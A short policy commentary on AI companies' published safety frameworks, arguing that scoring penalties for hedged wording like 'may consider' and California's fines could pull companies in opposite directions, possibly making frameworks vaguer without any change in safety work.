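Published promises have some value even when a company makes them to get a better score. Journalists can ask whether the company kept them, and California can now fine it if it didn't. But scores and fines give companies conflicting incentives. Stelling and colleagues take off marks for phrases such as "may consider", because outsiders can't check a promise that the company is free to ignore. A company's lawyers may want those phrases because a regulator would struggle to prove that the company had broken such a promise. If the fines became large enough to worry companies, their frameworks might become vaguer and their scores might fall, even if their safety teams' work hadn't changed.
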